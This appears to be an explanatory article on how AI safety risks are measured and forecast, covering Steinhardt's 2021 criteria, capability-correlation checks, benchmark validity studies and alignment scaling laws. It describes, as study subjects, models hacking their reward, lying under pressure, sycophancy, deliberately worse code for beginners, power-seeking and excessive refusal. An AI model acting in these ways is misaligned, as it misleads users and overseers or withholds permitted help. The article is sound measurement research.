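# Measuring and forecasting risks in deep learning systems: what makes a good safety measurement

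## The 2021 criteria for a good safety measurement, and the terms they use

Measuring risks from deep learning is a branch of AI safety research. Researchers try to quantify the ways an AI system can act against the wishes of the people who build or use it, and to predict from those measurements how later, more capable systems will behave. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out criteria for a good measurement of this kind in a call for grant proposals for Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, gave input. Steinhardt was writing for researchers who already knew how deep learning systems learn.

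### How a language model learns

A deep learning system learns from examples instead of following rules that people write out. Engineers build it as a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple connected units. When the network's output for an example is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. A model's size is the number of its parameters, and its training compute is the amount of calculation used to set them.

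The first stage of training a language model is pre-training, in which the network learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but can only continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

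This further training is called post-training. Developers first train the base model on many good answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs (prompts) into text or actions.

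No one can write a formula that scores how helpful or considerate an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a single number. In the common Bradley–Terry version, if answers A and B get the numbers r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If the numbers are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's number is three higher, it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded comparisons. The policy then trains against the reward model, which can score far more answers than human judges could.

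A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective", and a policy that trains against it too hard drifts towards whatever the proxy favours, such as length. Developers now also make heavy use of verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code. This removes the human judge, but the score can still differ from what the developers intended, because code can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to ensure.

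### Lack of skill and alignment failure

A model may give a wrong answer because it isn't capable of a better one. Its capabilities are the things it can do when someone prompts or trains it to show them, and ordinary progress tends to fix a lack of capability. In an alignment failure, the model acts against what its developers or users intend for some reason other than a lack of capability.

Barnes proposed a way to tell the two apart in her *Call for research on evaluating alignment*. She defined a model as misaligned if it gives output B when the user would prefer A, even though it can give A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. The definition does not depend on what the model wants, if it wants anything. These abilities are hard to establish, because an observer sees only B and needs other evidence that the model could have given A. One commenter also objected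 that A and B cannot keep one meaning throughout the definition, whether as particular outputs or as properties of outputs, though he accepted the definition as a rule of thumb.

### The call and its idea of a measurement

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, by Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, described a worry that systems more capable than people could acquire objectives nobody intended and seek power to pursue them. Beckstead and Bergal cautioned that this view might not represent the whole foundation. They thought rewards from human judges might not prevent the problem, because some behaviour is too complex for people to assess, a system might deceive its judges, and good conduct in training might not carry over to new circumstances. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years, whether they worked at a university, at a company or independently.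 Bergal posted the documents on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021 as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. Steinhardt's was one of four research directions; the others were better techniques for human feedback, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and truthful AI.

Steinhardt used "measurement" to mean any reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, tied to a phenomenon of interest. A familiar example is accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Other examples are a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training, and the rate at which two models disagree. A researcher could also ask a model a few hundred questions that invite a common misconception and count how often the model repeats it. Subjective judgements can be measurements too, if several human raters make them consistently.

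He ruled out a single anecdote, a thought experiment, a theorem and a method that improves performance. All of these can be good research, but an anecdote doesn't show how often something happens, and thought experiments and theorems don't involve observing a trained system. A new method changes the system, but someone still has to measure the effect.

### The failures he wanted measured

Steinhardt picked three failures that could plausibly get worse as models become more capable. In reward hacking, which he called "objective hacking", a system scores well on its training objective in a way its designers did not want. Similarly, call centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they close may hang up on difficult customers. He was especially worried about cases where people judge the system, because it can then score well by misleading them.

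Competent misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from its training data. For example, a taxi driver who had trained only with passengers going to the airport might navigate a new city well but take everyone to the airport. He would do more damage than a driver who got lost, and his failure would be harder to spot.

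Intent misalignment comes closest to Barnes's definition: the model gives a worse output than it is capable of, although it can understand the request. Steinhardt's example is a coding assistant that writes correct code for a professional and buggy code for a beginner. One might expect this from a model that was first trained to continue a text in the style in which it began.

Steinhardt also asked for work on unexpected new capabilities, to guard against failures that researchers could not yet name, since a skill that appears suddenly leaves little time for a technical or political response. Past models gave him reason to think that capabilities would improve at an uneven pace. In results for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and its smaller versions, a fourfold increase in size raised one translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase raised accuracy on a test of everyday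 physical reasoning only from 65% to 85%. He wanted to know what determines the pace and which early signs might have warned of a jump. He was thinking mainly of deception, hacking, acquiring resources and a system's ability to model its own training process.

### Five criteria, four checks

Steinhardt said he would judge proposals on five criteria: being forward-looking, soundness of measurement, topicality, richness of the data source, and quality of methodology. Soundness of measurement and quality of methodology overlap so much that they amount to one check, leaving four.

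The topicality criterion checks for relevance. A proposal had to address one of the topics above or justify its bearing on the long-term safety of AI, and it had to concern large deep learning systems. Applicants who proposed a failure of their own choosing also had to argue that it does or plausibly will occur in large systems, that it should get worse as capabilities grow, and that it has some connection to the alignment problem. The last requirement is the most selective, because better engineering will fix many problems with AI systems without help from safety researchers.

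Looking forward means that a result should inform expectations about future systems. Steinhardt ranked evidence with anecdotes at the bottom and quantitative laws at the top, and he placed extra value on studies of how a failure changes with the size of the model or its data.

Varied data matters because a pattern in a narrow dataset may be a quirk of that dataset. In his example from image recognition, many, but not all, trends on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, also hold on the much larger and more diverse ImageNet. Trends on MNIST, which contains only handwritten digits, often don't hold on either of the other two.

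The remaining criterion is soundness. Any measurement captures only part of what it is supposed to measure, and Steinhardt asked whether the researchers had looked for those limits and reduced them. Under methodology, he listed ways to do this: estimating the noise, confirming that the number moves when the phenomenon does, adding baselines and controls, and comparing the result with other measures of the same thing. It is hard to find and reduce a measurement's limits without these methods, so it makes sense to treat the two requests as one check.

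Steinhardt would judge a proposal against the state of knowledge at the time, so any systematic study has value where only anecdotes exist, and even MNIST would be worth having in a world without image benchmarks. A measurement that was good enough in 2021 may therefore not be good enough now. He also counted null results. Without that rule, a field that measures dangers would publish only the ones it found. A team that looks for machine deception and finds none has still learned something, provided it made a serious attempt.

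### Why measure at all

Steinhardt reasoned that most people do not want to build harmful AI but do not know how large the risks are or what form they will take, and that a risk attracts money and effort more easily once someone has defined and measured it. Measuring harms also puts political pressure on developers who are indifferent. Many machine-learning researchers found talk of deceptive AI speculative, and he thought concrete examples that become more frequent in larger models might persuade them, though he doubted that better conceptual arguments would. He thought good projects in the area could use $10 million or more. In response to the objection that the most distant risks cannot be measured before they arrive, he said that researchers can study analogous behaviour in present systems.

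The argument assumes that somebody will act on the numbers, and not everyone agrees. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* invited proposals on capability testing in 2025. One reader replied that no decision could rest on current tests and that the companies' safety frameworks were a form of "safety-washing". The foundation answered that existing tests give some evidence and already feed into proposals for governance, but need to be harder and more robust before anyone relies on them. This seems about right, and it makes the quality of measurements matter more than their number.

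Steinhardt also thought his colleagues had too narrow an idea of measurement. Machine learning had developed around benchmarks and competition for the top score, but datasets can also help researchers understand models. For example, researchers used small artificial datasets to discover "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalize correctly after long training. Researchers can also look beyond inputs and outputs by visualizing what parts of a network respond to, computing how much a given training example influenced the result, or scrambling a component to see what breaks. He compared studying only a model's outputs to studying only an animal's behaviour, which is useful but incomplete.

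### What the foundation funded, then and later

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists grants made in April 2022 to 24 recipients, totaling $14,459,002 across all directions of the call. Only two recipients, David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, were listed under measuring and forecasting risks, compared with seven each for human feedback and for truthful AI. The total later rose to $16,604,737, according to a list with the same title from Good Ventures, the foundation's main funding partner. That list, updated in May 2025, has the same two names under measurement. Neither list divides the money by direction or shows whether measurement had so few recipients because few good proposals arrived or because few survived review. Two recipients were a small start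 for an area in which Steinhardt saw room for $10 million.

The foundation went on to spend more on measuring capabilities. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks of agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and work through many steps towards a goal. It had made $25 million in grants by the following July. This time it wanted "three Cs". The first was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how closely a score reflects the property, or construct, it is meant to measure. A person's answer to "How satisfied with your life are you?" is a doubtful measure of well-being if people like to appear content. The second was consequential tasks, the hardest of which should take a human expert a few hours or more. The third was a continuous scale, so that scores rise gradually rather than jump. For the capability tests it invited in 2025,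 Coefficient Giving required relevance to global catastrophe, a focus on agents, construct validity, tasks difficult enough to challenge world-class experts, and good scientific practice.

| Check from 2021 | Nearest later requirement for capability benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Relevance to alignment | Consequential tasks (2023); relevance to global catastrophe (2025) |
| Looking forward | Continuous scale (2023); difficulty that resists saturation (2025) |
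| Varied data | None; ten or twenty tasks could suffice in 2023 |
| Soundness | Construct validity (both); best scientific practice (2025) |

The match is closest on soundness. On varied data, the foundation deliberately chose realistic tasks over a large number of tasks. In 2023 it was also willing to fund benchmarks on which the same agent gets different results from run to run. Such benchmarks can still meet Steinhardt's demand for a reproducible quantity, because an average over many runs can be reproducible even when a single run is not. Forecasting remained the weak point. In 2025 Coefficient Giving still described capability evaluations as "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development", and it invited separate research on how capabilities scale.

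The larger difference is the subject. The 2023 call excluded proposals to measure a model's alignment, values or ethics, or its refusal of harmful requests, because the foundation wanted to know what agents can do when they do not refuse. Another funder, Schmidt Sciences, has since made alignment central to a 2026 programme, which Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* advertises to its faculty. Schmidt Sciences asks researchers to "characterize and forecast misalignment" in frontier systems, and to develop evaluations whose scores both reflect the intended construct and predict later behaviour.

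## Checking that a score measures an alignment failure and not general ability

Many tests that developers call safety tests rank models in almost the same order as tests of mathematics or general knowledge. Their scores tend to rise with each generation of models regardless of safety work, so they fail Steinhardt's check for relevance. A researcher can check for this problem by first naming the property that the score should reflect, then arguing that the failures come from inadequate feedback or misgeneralization and that they should get worse as models become more capable, and finally comparing the score with other scores.

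### Naming the property

Honesty, for example, can mean telling the truth, saying what one believes, admitting doubt or not misleading people by omission. Someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour is honest in the second sense but not the first.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a four-level framework from political science for turning a word like this into a number. The background concept is the full range of meanings people give the word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to something an observer can see. The instrument is the materials and procedures that produce the numbers, such as prompts, instructions for annotators and scoring rules. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

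Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of honesty that illustrates all four levels.

| Level | Honesty in MASK |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "honest" |
| Systematized concept | A model is dishonest if what it states under pressure contradicts its own belief |
| Instrument | More than 1,500 hand-curated examples, with prompts that draw out the belief, prompts that apply pressure, and a comparison of the answers |
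| Measurements | The result on each example, and each model's overall score |

For instance, a researcher might ask a model a factual question, then give it the role of a company's spokesman and ask again in a setting where the true answer would embarrass the company. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having lied. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives when nobody is pressing it for a different one, and need not imply an inner life.

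Separating questions about the definition from questions about the instrument helps people see what they disagree about. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of test. In one, the operator gives the model private facts in its standing instructions and encourages it to tell the user a different story. A model that complies deceives the user but does what the operator wants, so whether this is an alignment failure depends on whose wishes count. Another tests whether a model will write disinformation on request, which seems closer to refusal of harmful requests than to honesty. Better prompts would not settle either issue, because both concern the definition. Whether a plain question draws out what a model "believes" is a question about the instrument.

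In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observed that machine learning researchers often seem to build measurement instruments for a broad concept without first defining it precisely. According to Ren and colleagues, this led to a number of honesty benchmarks that actually measured accuracy. When they measured the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models scored well on existing truthfulness benchmarks but still showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

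### Arguing that it is an alignment failure

It is easy to argue that inadequate feedback causes dishonesty. If the judges in RLHF miss a pleasing falsehood, training makes similar falsehoods more likely. Misgeneralization could also be the cause, since a model that has learned to stay in role and follow instructions may keep doing so when the role calls for a lie. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because the model gave a different answer when it was not under pressure.

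Honesty may get worse as models become more capable, because a more capable model can produce falsehoods that are harder to catch, and judges may then reward more of them. The MASK results support this only in part. Unlike accuracy, honesty did not improve with model size, but it did not get worse either.

These arguments make predictions, and a plausible argument can still be wrong. The next step is to see how the scores behave.

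### Computing the capabilities correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simple four-stage test of whether a safety score really measures general ability.

1. Collect the scores of several models on several capability benchmarks. Put them in a table, or matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In each column, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread. Call the result B.
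2. Find the first principal component of B. This is a list of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Out of all such lists, it is the one that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible.
3. Project each model onto the component: multiply its standardized scores by the weights and add them up. The total is the model's capabilities score. In symbols, model i gets (B·PC₁)ᵢ.
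4. Arrange the safety scores so that higher means safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

The second stage is easiest to see with two benchmarks on which the same models tend to do well. Both weights are then 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both benchmarks gets 1.41, while a model that is one above on the first and one below on the second gets 0. Software sometimes reverses the signs of all the weights, so users should check that better models get higher scores. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores among their 26 chat models, so it can reasonably be treated as a rough measure of general ability.

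Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the models. It runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, through 0 to 1, when they are identical. If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models have these ranks, with 5 as the best:

| Model | Ability rank | Safety rank | d² |
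|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, but five models are too few to rely on. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation this high about 7% of the time.

### What the 2024 correlations showed

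Ren and colleagues write their correlations as percentages, so 0.8 would appear as 80%. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Test | Property that a high score should reflect | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
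| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking play in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. MT-Bench is therefore as closely related to general ability as one capability benchmark usually is to another. This is unsurprising, since people prefer competent assistants. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low, but this cutoff is a convention with no theoretical basis.

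"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" reports that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it covers correlate highly with general capability. The danger is safetywashing, which means passing off an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on truthfulness.

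The numbers are out of date because they come from models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are several generations old. A capabilities correlation depends on both the test and the set of models, so researchers need to recompute it when either changes.

The correlation between calibration and general ability also depends on how calibration is measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A direct measure of the mismatch had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam. The Brier score, a common alternative, had a correlation of 95.5%. It averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This average is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model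 becomes more accurate. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% gets a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but lower scores are better, so the second model appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

Ren and colleagues concluded from this that verbal arguments are a poor guide to what a safety test measures. One of their examples was robustness to inputs designed to cause errors. One could argue that this robustness depends on intelligence, because a clever system would see through simple tricks, or that it doesn't, because clever people still fall for optical illusions. Neither argument would have predicted both of the correlations they found with general ability, which were 81.5% for a set of language puzzles written to fool earlier models and −28.4% for an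 attack that adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request.

This is a good reason to measure, but we still need the arguments. WMDP's correlation with capability is strongly negative because the test measures knowledge of biology, which more capable models have more of, and then inverts the score. The danger is real, but the correlation doesn't show that the model is acting against anyone's wishes. Sycophancy also gets worse with capability, but the argument about feedback gives us a separate reason to suspect an alignment failure, since judges tend to like agreement and training can therefore reward it.

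### What a high or a low correlation leaves open

A risk can be real even when safety scores correlate highly with ability. Spearman's method uses only the models' rank order, so it ignores how often they fail. If five models, from the weakest to the strongest, gave dangerous answers 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correlation between safety and ability would be 1, but the best model would still give dangerous answers 10% of the time. The correlation may also have a cause other than ability. For example, developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so safety and ability would rise together without one causing the other.

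Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. This is sensible advice about research priorities, but it does not justify releasing a model that still has a problem scaling is expected to fix.

A low correlation with general ability is even weaker evidence that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random numbers would have almost no correlation with anything. Neither would a test that nearly every model passes, because the ranking would be mostly luck. A low correlation makes it less likely that the scores reflect general ability, but other evidence is needed to show what the test does measure.

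Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing two kinds of safety training on the same base model, which holds ability fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt that this solves much in practice, because once a benchmark becomes popular, people use it to compare different models anyway. They prefer tests designed to control for ability, such as the direct measure of calibration.

### Comparing safety tests with one another

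Psychologists have long used two further checks, convergent and discriminant validity. Tests have convergent validity when they agree with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity when they agree less with tests of different properties. A thermometer, for example, should agree with another thermometer more than with a barometer. The capabilities correlation is a discriminant check because it measures unwanted agreement between safety and ability scores.

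In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They sorted the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, into four capability concepts (such as reasoning and knowledge) and seven safety concepts (such as bias, privacy and refusal). They ran every model on every benchmark, sampling 1,000 items from the larger ones, and computed Spearman's correlation between the model rankings for each pair of benchmarks.

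The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model's score was too close to the median model's. The other four seemed to rank models by whether they used the right answer format. In one of these, the prompt required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same capability concept agreed well, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Two developers who each report a good score for "bias" could therefore have shown quite different things.

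The capability benchmarks had a different problem, which was that rankings on a reasoning benchmark matched those on a knowledge benchmark about as closely as those on another reasoning benchmark. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were also slightly closer to capability rankings than to rankings for other safety concepts. The average gap was only 0.04, so this is much weaker evidence than the disagreement between benchmarks for the same safety concept.

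#### The effect of the test format

Desai and colleagues also asked whether benchmarks agree because they measure the same thing or because they use the same method. They compared bias scores for race and gender. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between gender and race scores from the same benchmark than between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks.

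They then took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and estimated how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted agreement between benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that a language model grades. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the formats into just two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

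This comparison can't easily separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the concept, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a model as grader and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, does support the view that format matters, since its rankings are closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. The bias comparison seems to be stronger evidence for that view.

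#### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

In one item from BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues measured how strongly BBQ accuracy correlated with the reasoning benchmarks, on average, and subtracted the average strength of its correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning more closely than bias.

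BBQ also has a bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark from the study's collection that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Higher BBQ accuracy could come from better reasoning.

A score meant to measure knowledge can also reflect a model's willingness to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, and the scoring rule counted refusals as wrong answers. Its low score reflects those refusals as well as any gaps in its knowledge. A developer who wanted to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals would need a different test.

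#### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal tests measured different things, as the designers had hoped. Refusal tests use harmful requests that a model should decline, while over-refusal tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous but that a model should answer. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusal, so developers need both tests to tell good judgement from excessive caution.

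Desai and colleagues checked this with individual answers as well as rankings. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. The prediction score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Separate abilities improved it by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for two benchmarks of the same safety concept. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing a refusal test with an over-refusal test.

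Some of that gain may arise because the single-ability version cannot represent two tests that rank models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues mention reversing the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to deal with this, but not for refusal. The rankings are safer evidence for two properties, because a correlation of −0.42 is far from the −1 expected if both tests measured a single tendency to refuse.

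#### How far to trust the findings

Desai and colleagues repeated their main tests on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of nine results held in both groups. The ninth went in the same direction, but there were too few models to be sure. The gap between agreement on capabilities and agreement on safety grew from 0.21 in the older group to 0.38 in the newer one, so the problem has not gone away. All nine results also held when a different language model graded four of the benchmarks. However, the study covers only single exchanges, so it provides little evidence about tests in which agents carry out long tasks.

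Tests of the same safety concept may agree weakly because some of them are bad, or because people use one word for several properties, each of which a good test can measure. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It is useful even though it adds up five signs that need not go together. Safety may be similar, since what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. They therefore treat low agreement as a reason to look at a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is badly built. They did not remove the effect of general ability from their correlations, though they suggest that others do so by subtracting the part of each score that the first principal component predicts.

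### Looking inside a single score

If models fail different items in a benchmark, the items may measure several properties, or one property at several levels of difficulty. The audit *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) tried to determine which was true of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford that averages five datasets into one number. It examined the four datasets that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated the models.

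HarmBench has plain harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on 398 items to compare versions of item response theory that gave each model one or more abilities. Every version allowed for differences in item difficulty. The best version with one ability assigned a typical probability of about 72% to the actual outcomes of held-out answers. A version with a separate ability for each kind of request raised this to about 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data.

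The copyright items differed most from the others. A model's tendency on plain requests correlated at 0.785 with its tendency on requests in a scenario, but at only 0.451 with its tendency on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mainly on what the model memorized in training. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly. The evidence against a single score is therefore strong for the whole benchmark but much weaker for the part most people would think of as refusal.

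Stewart and colleagues also compared the 21 OpenAI models with the 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured one tendency, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall level should pass any given item equally often, but on 13 items they did not. When the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between the developers came from combining different kinds of items into one score. It does not rule out real differences, because the method estimates a model's level from the same items it is testing, which may hide those differences.

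Two language models graded the answers in the audit, and an answer passed only if both gave it a perfect mark. The original HarmBench grader might have produced a different pattern. Even so, anyone who reads the overall HELM Safety score as a measure of refusal is relying mainly on one dataset, which mixes at least two kinds of behaviour.

### What a reader should ask to see

Most published benchmarks don't include enough information to make these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar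 concepts, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers sometimes disagreed in their coding, and the review left out tests that companies publish without peer review, so the exact percentages matter less than the general picture.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Someone who has only to judge a safety score can ask for a shorter list:

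- A definition of the property, including what it leaves out, and separate scores for any parts that might not go together.
- A reason to think that failures come from feedback or misgeneralization, with evidence that the model was capable of doing better.
- The capabilities correlation, with the number of models, their names and dates, and an error bar.
- The correlation with another test of the same property in a different format, and with a test of something the property could be mistaken for. For refusal, that means over-refusal.
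- The spread of scores, to show that the test still separates current models.
- A sample of failures, so that the reader can see whether they look like the property in question or like formatting errors, refusals and bad reasoning.

Few developers will supply everything on the list, but outsiders can calculate the correlations themselves. Desai and colleagues have released the answers and scores of all 53 models. A researcher with a new safety test can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with those from dozens of existing benchmarks.

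## Finding out whether a failure grows or shrinks as models improve

A score can pass the relevance check and still describe only the models already tested. Steinhardt also called for forward-looking measurements.

### From an example to a law

In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, Steinhardt ranked four kinds of knowledge by how much they help with forecasts. The table applies his ranking to sycophancy.

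| Kind of knowledge | Example | What it lets one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An example | A chatbot agrees with a user that 7 × 8 is 54 | Later models might do this too |
| A systematic study | A count of how often one model accepts false claims, over many topics | How often a similar model will do it in similar conversations |
| The direction of the trend | The rate is higher in the larger models of a family | Whether to expect more or less of it from the next model |
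| A quantitative law | An equation that links the rate to model size | How much to expect, and at what size the rate will pass a given limit |

A law is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction that only gives a direction. "The next model will be more sycophantic" is true whether the rate of sycophancy rises by one point or by fifty, but an equation that predicts a rate of 40% is wrong if the rate is 15%.

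### Measuring a trend

A researcher first has to choose a measure of capability for the horizontal axis of the graph. Parameters are easy to count in open models, but models of the same size are more capable when trained on more data, and many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Training compute reflects the amount of data but not better algorithms. An ability score, like the capabilities score in the previous section, reflects every source of improvement and lets researchers compare different model families, but its quality depends on the tests behind it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recommends plotting the results against all three.

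The training recipe should be the same at every model size. If a developer gives its largest model twice as much safety training as the others, anyone who compares the sizes will mistake the effect of the training for an effect of size. Commercial model families rarely come close to this ideal, but Pythia, a set of open research models, does because all its sizes were trained on the same data in the same order.

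The researcher then measures the failure at each size and fits a curve, often a power law, y = aN^α, where y is the measure of failure, N is the size and α is the scaling exponent. If α is 0.5, y is 10 times as large for a model 100 times the size. A power law is a straight line with slope α on logarithmic axes, so the researcher can fit it with ordinary linear regression on the logarithms. Canale recommends at least five sizes over a hundredfold range. Even then, the measurement at each size has to be accurate to about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1.

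A good fit to existing data is weak evidence, since many curves can pass close to five points. A better test is to leave out the largest model, predict its result with an error range, and compare the prediction with the measurement. Researchers can use the same method to choose between curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to past data on four capability metrics and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit.

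### Canale's alignment burden

Scaling laws for capability have existed since 2020, but Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to make a model safe grows with its size. Canale calls this effort the alignment burden and models it as

B(N) = aN^α,

with a separate a and α for each risk. A researcher can measure the burden in three ways:

- the number of distinct failures that a fixed team of testers finds with a fixed budget;
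- the amount of safety data or compute needed to bring the failure rate below a target;
- the capability that the model loses on the way to the target.

Canale compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of the budget, and Canale says that scaling helps. If α is about 1, the share stays the same. If α is above 1, the share grows without limit, which Canale calls alignment debt. Scaling can help in this sense even while the absolute burden rises. If α is 0.6, for example, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much correction.

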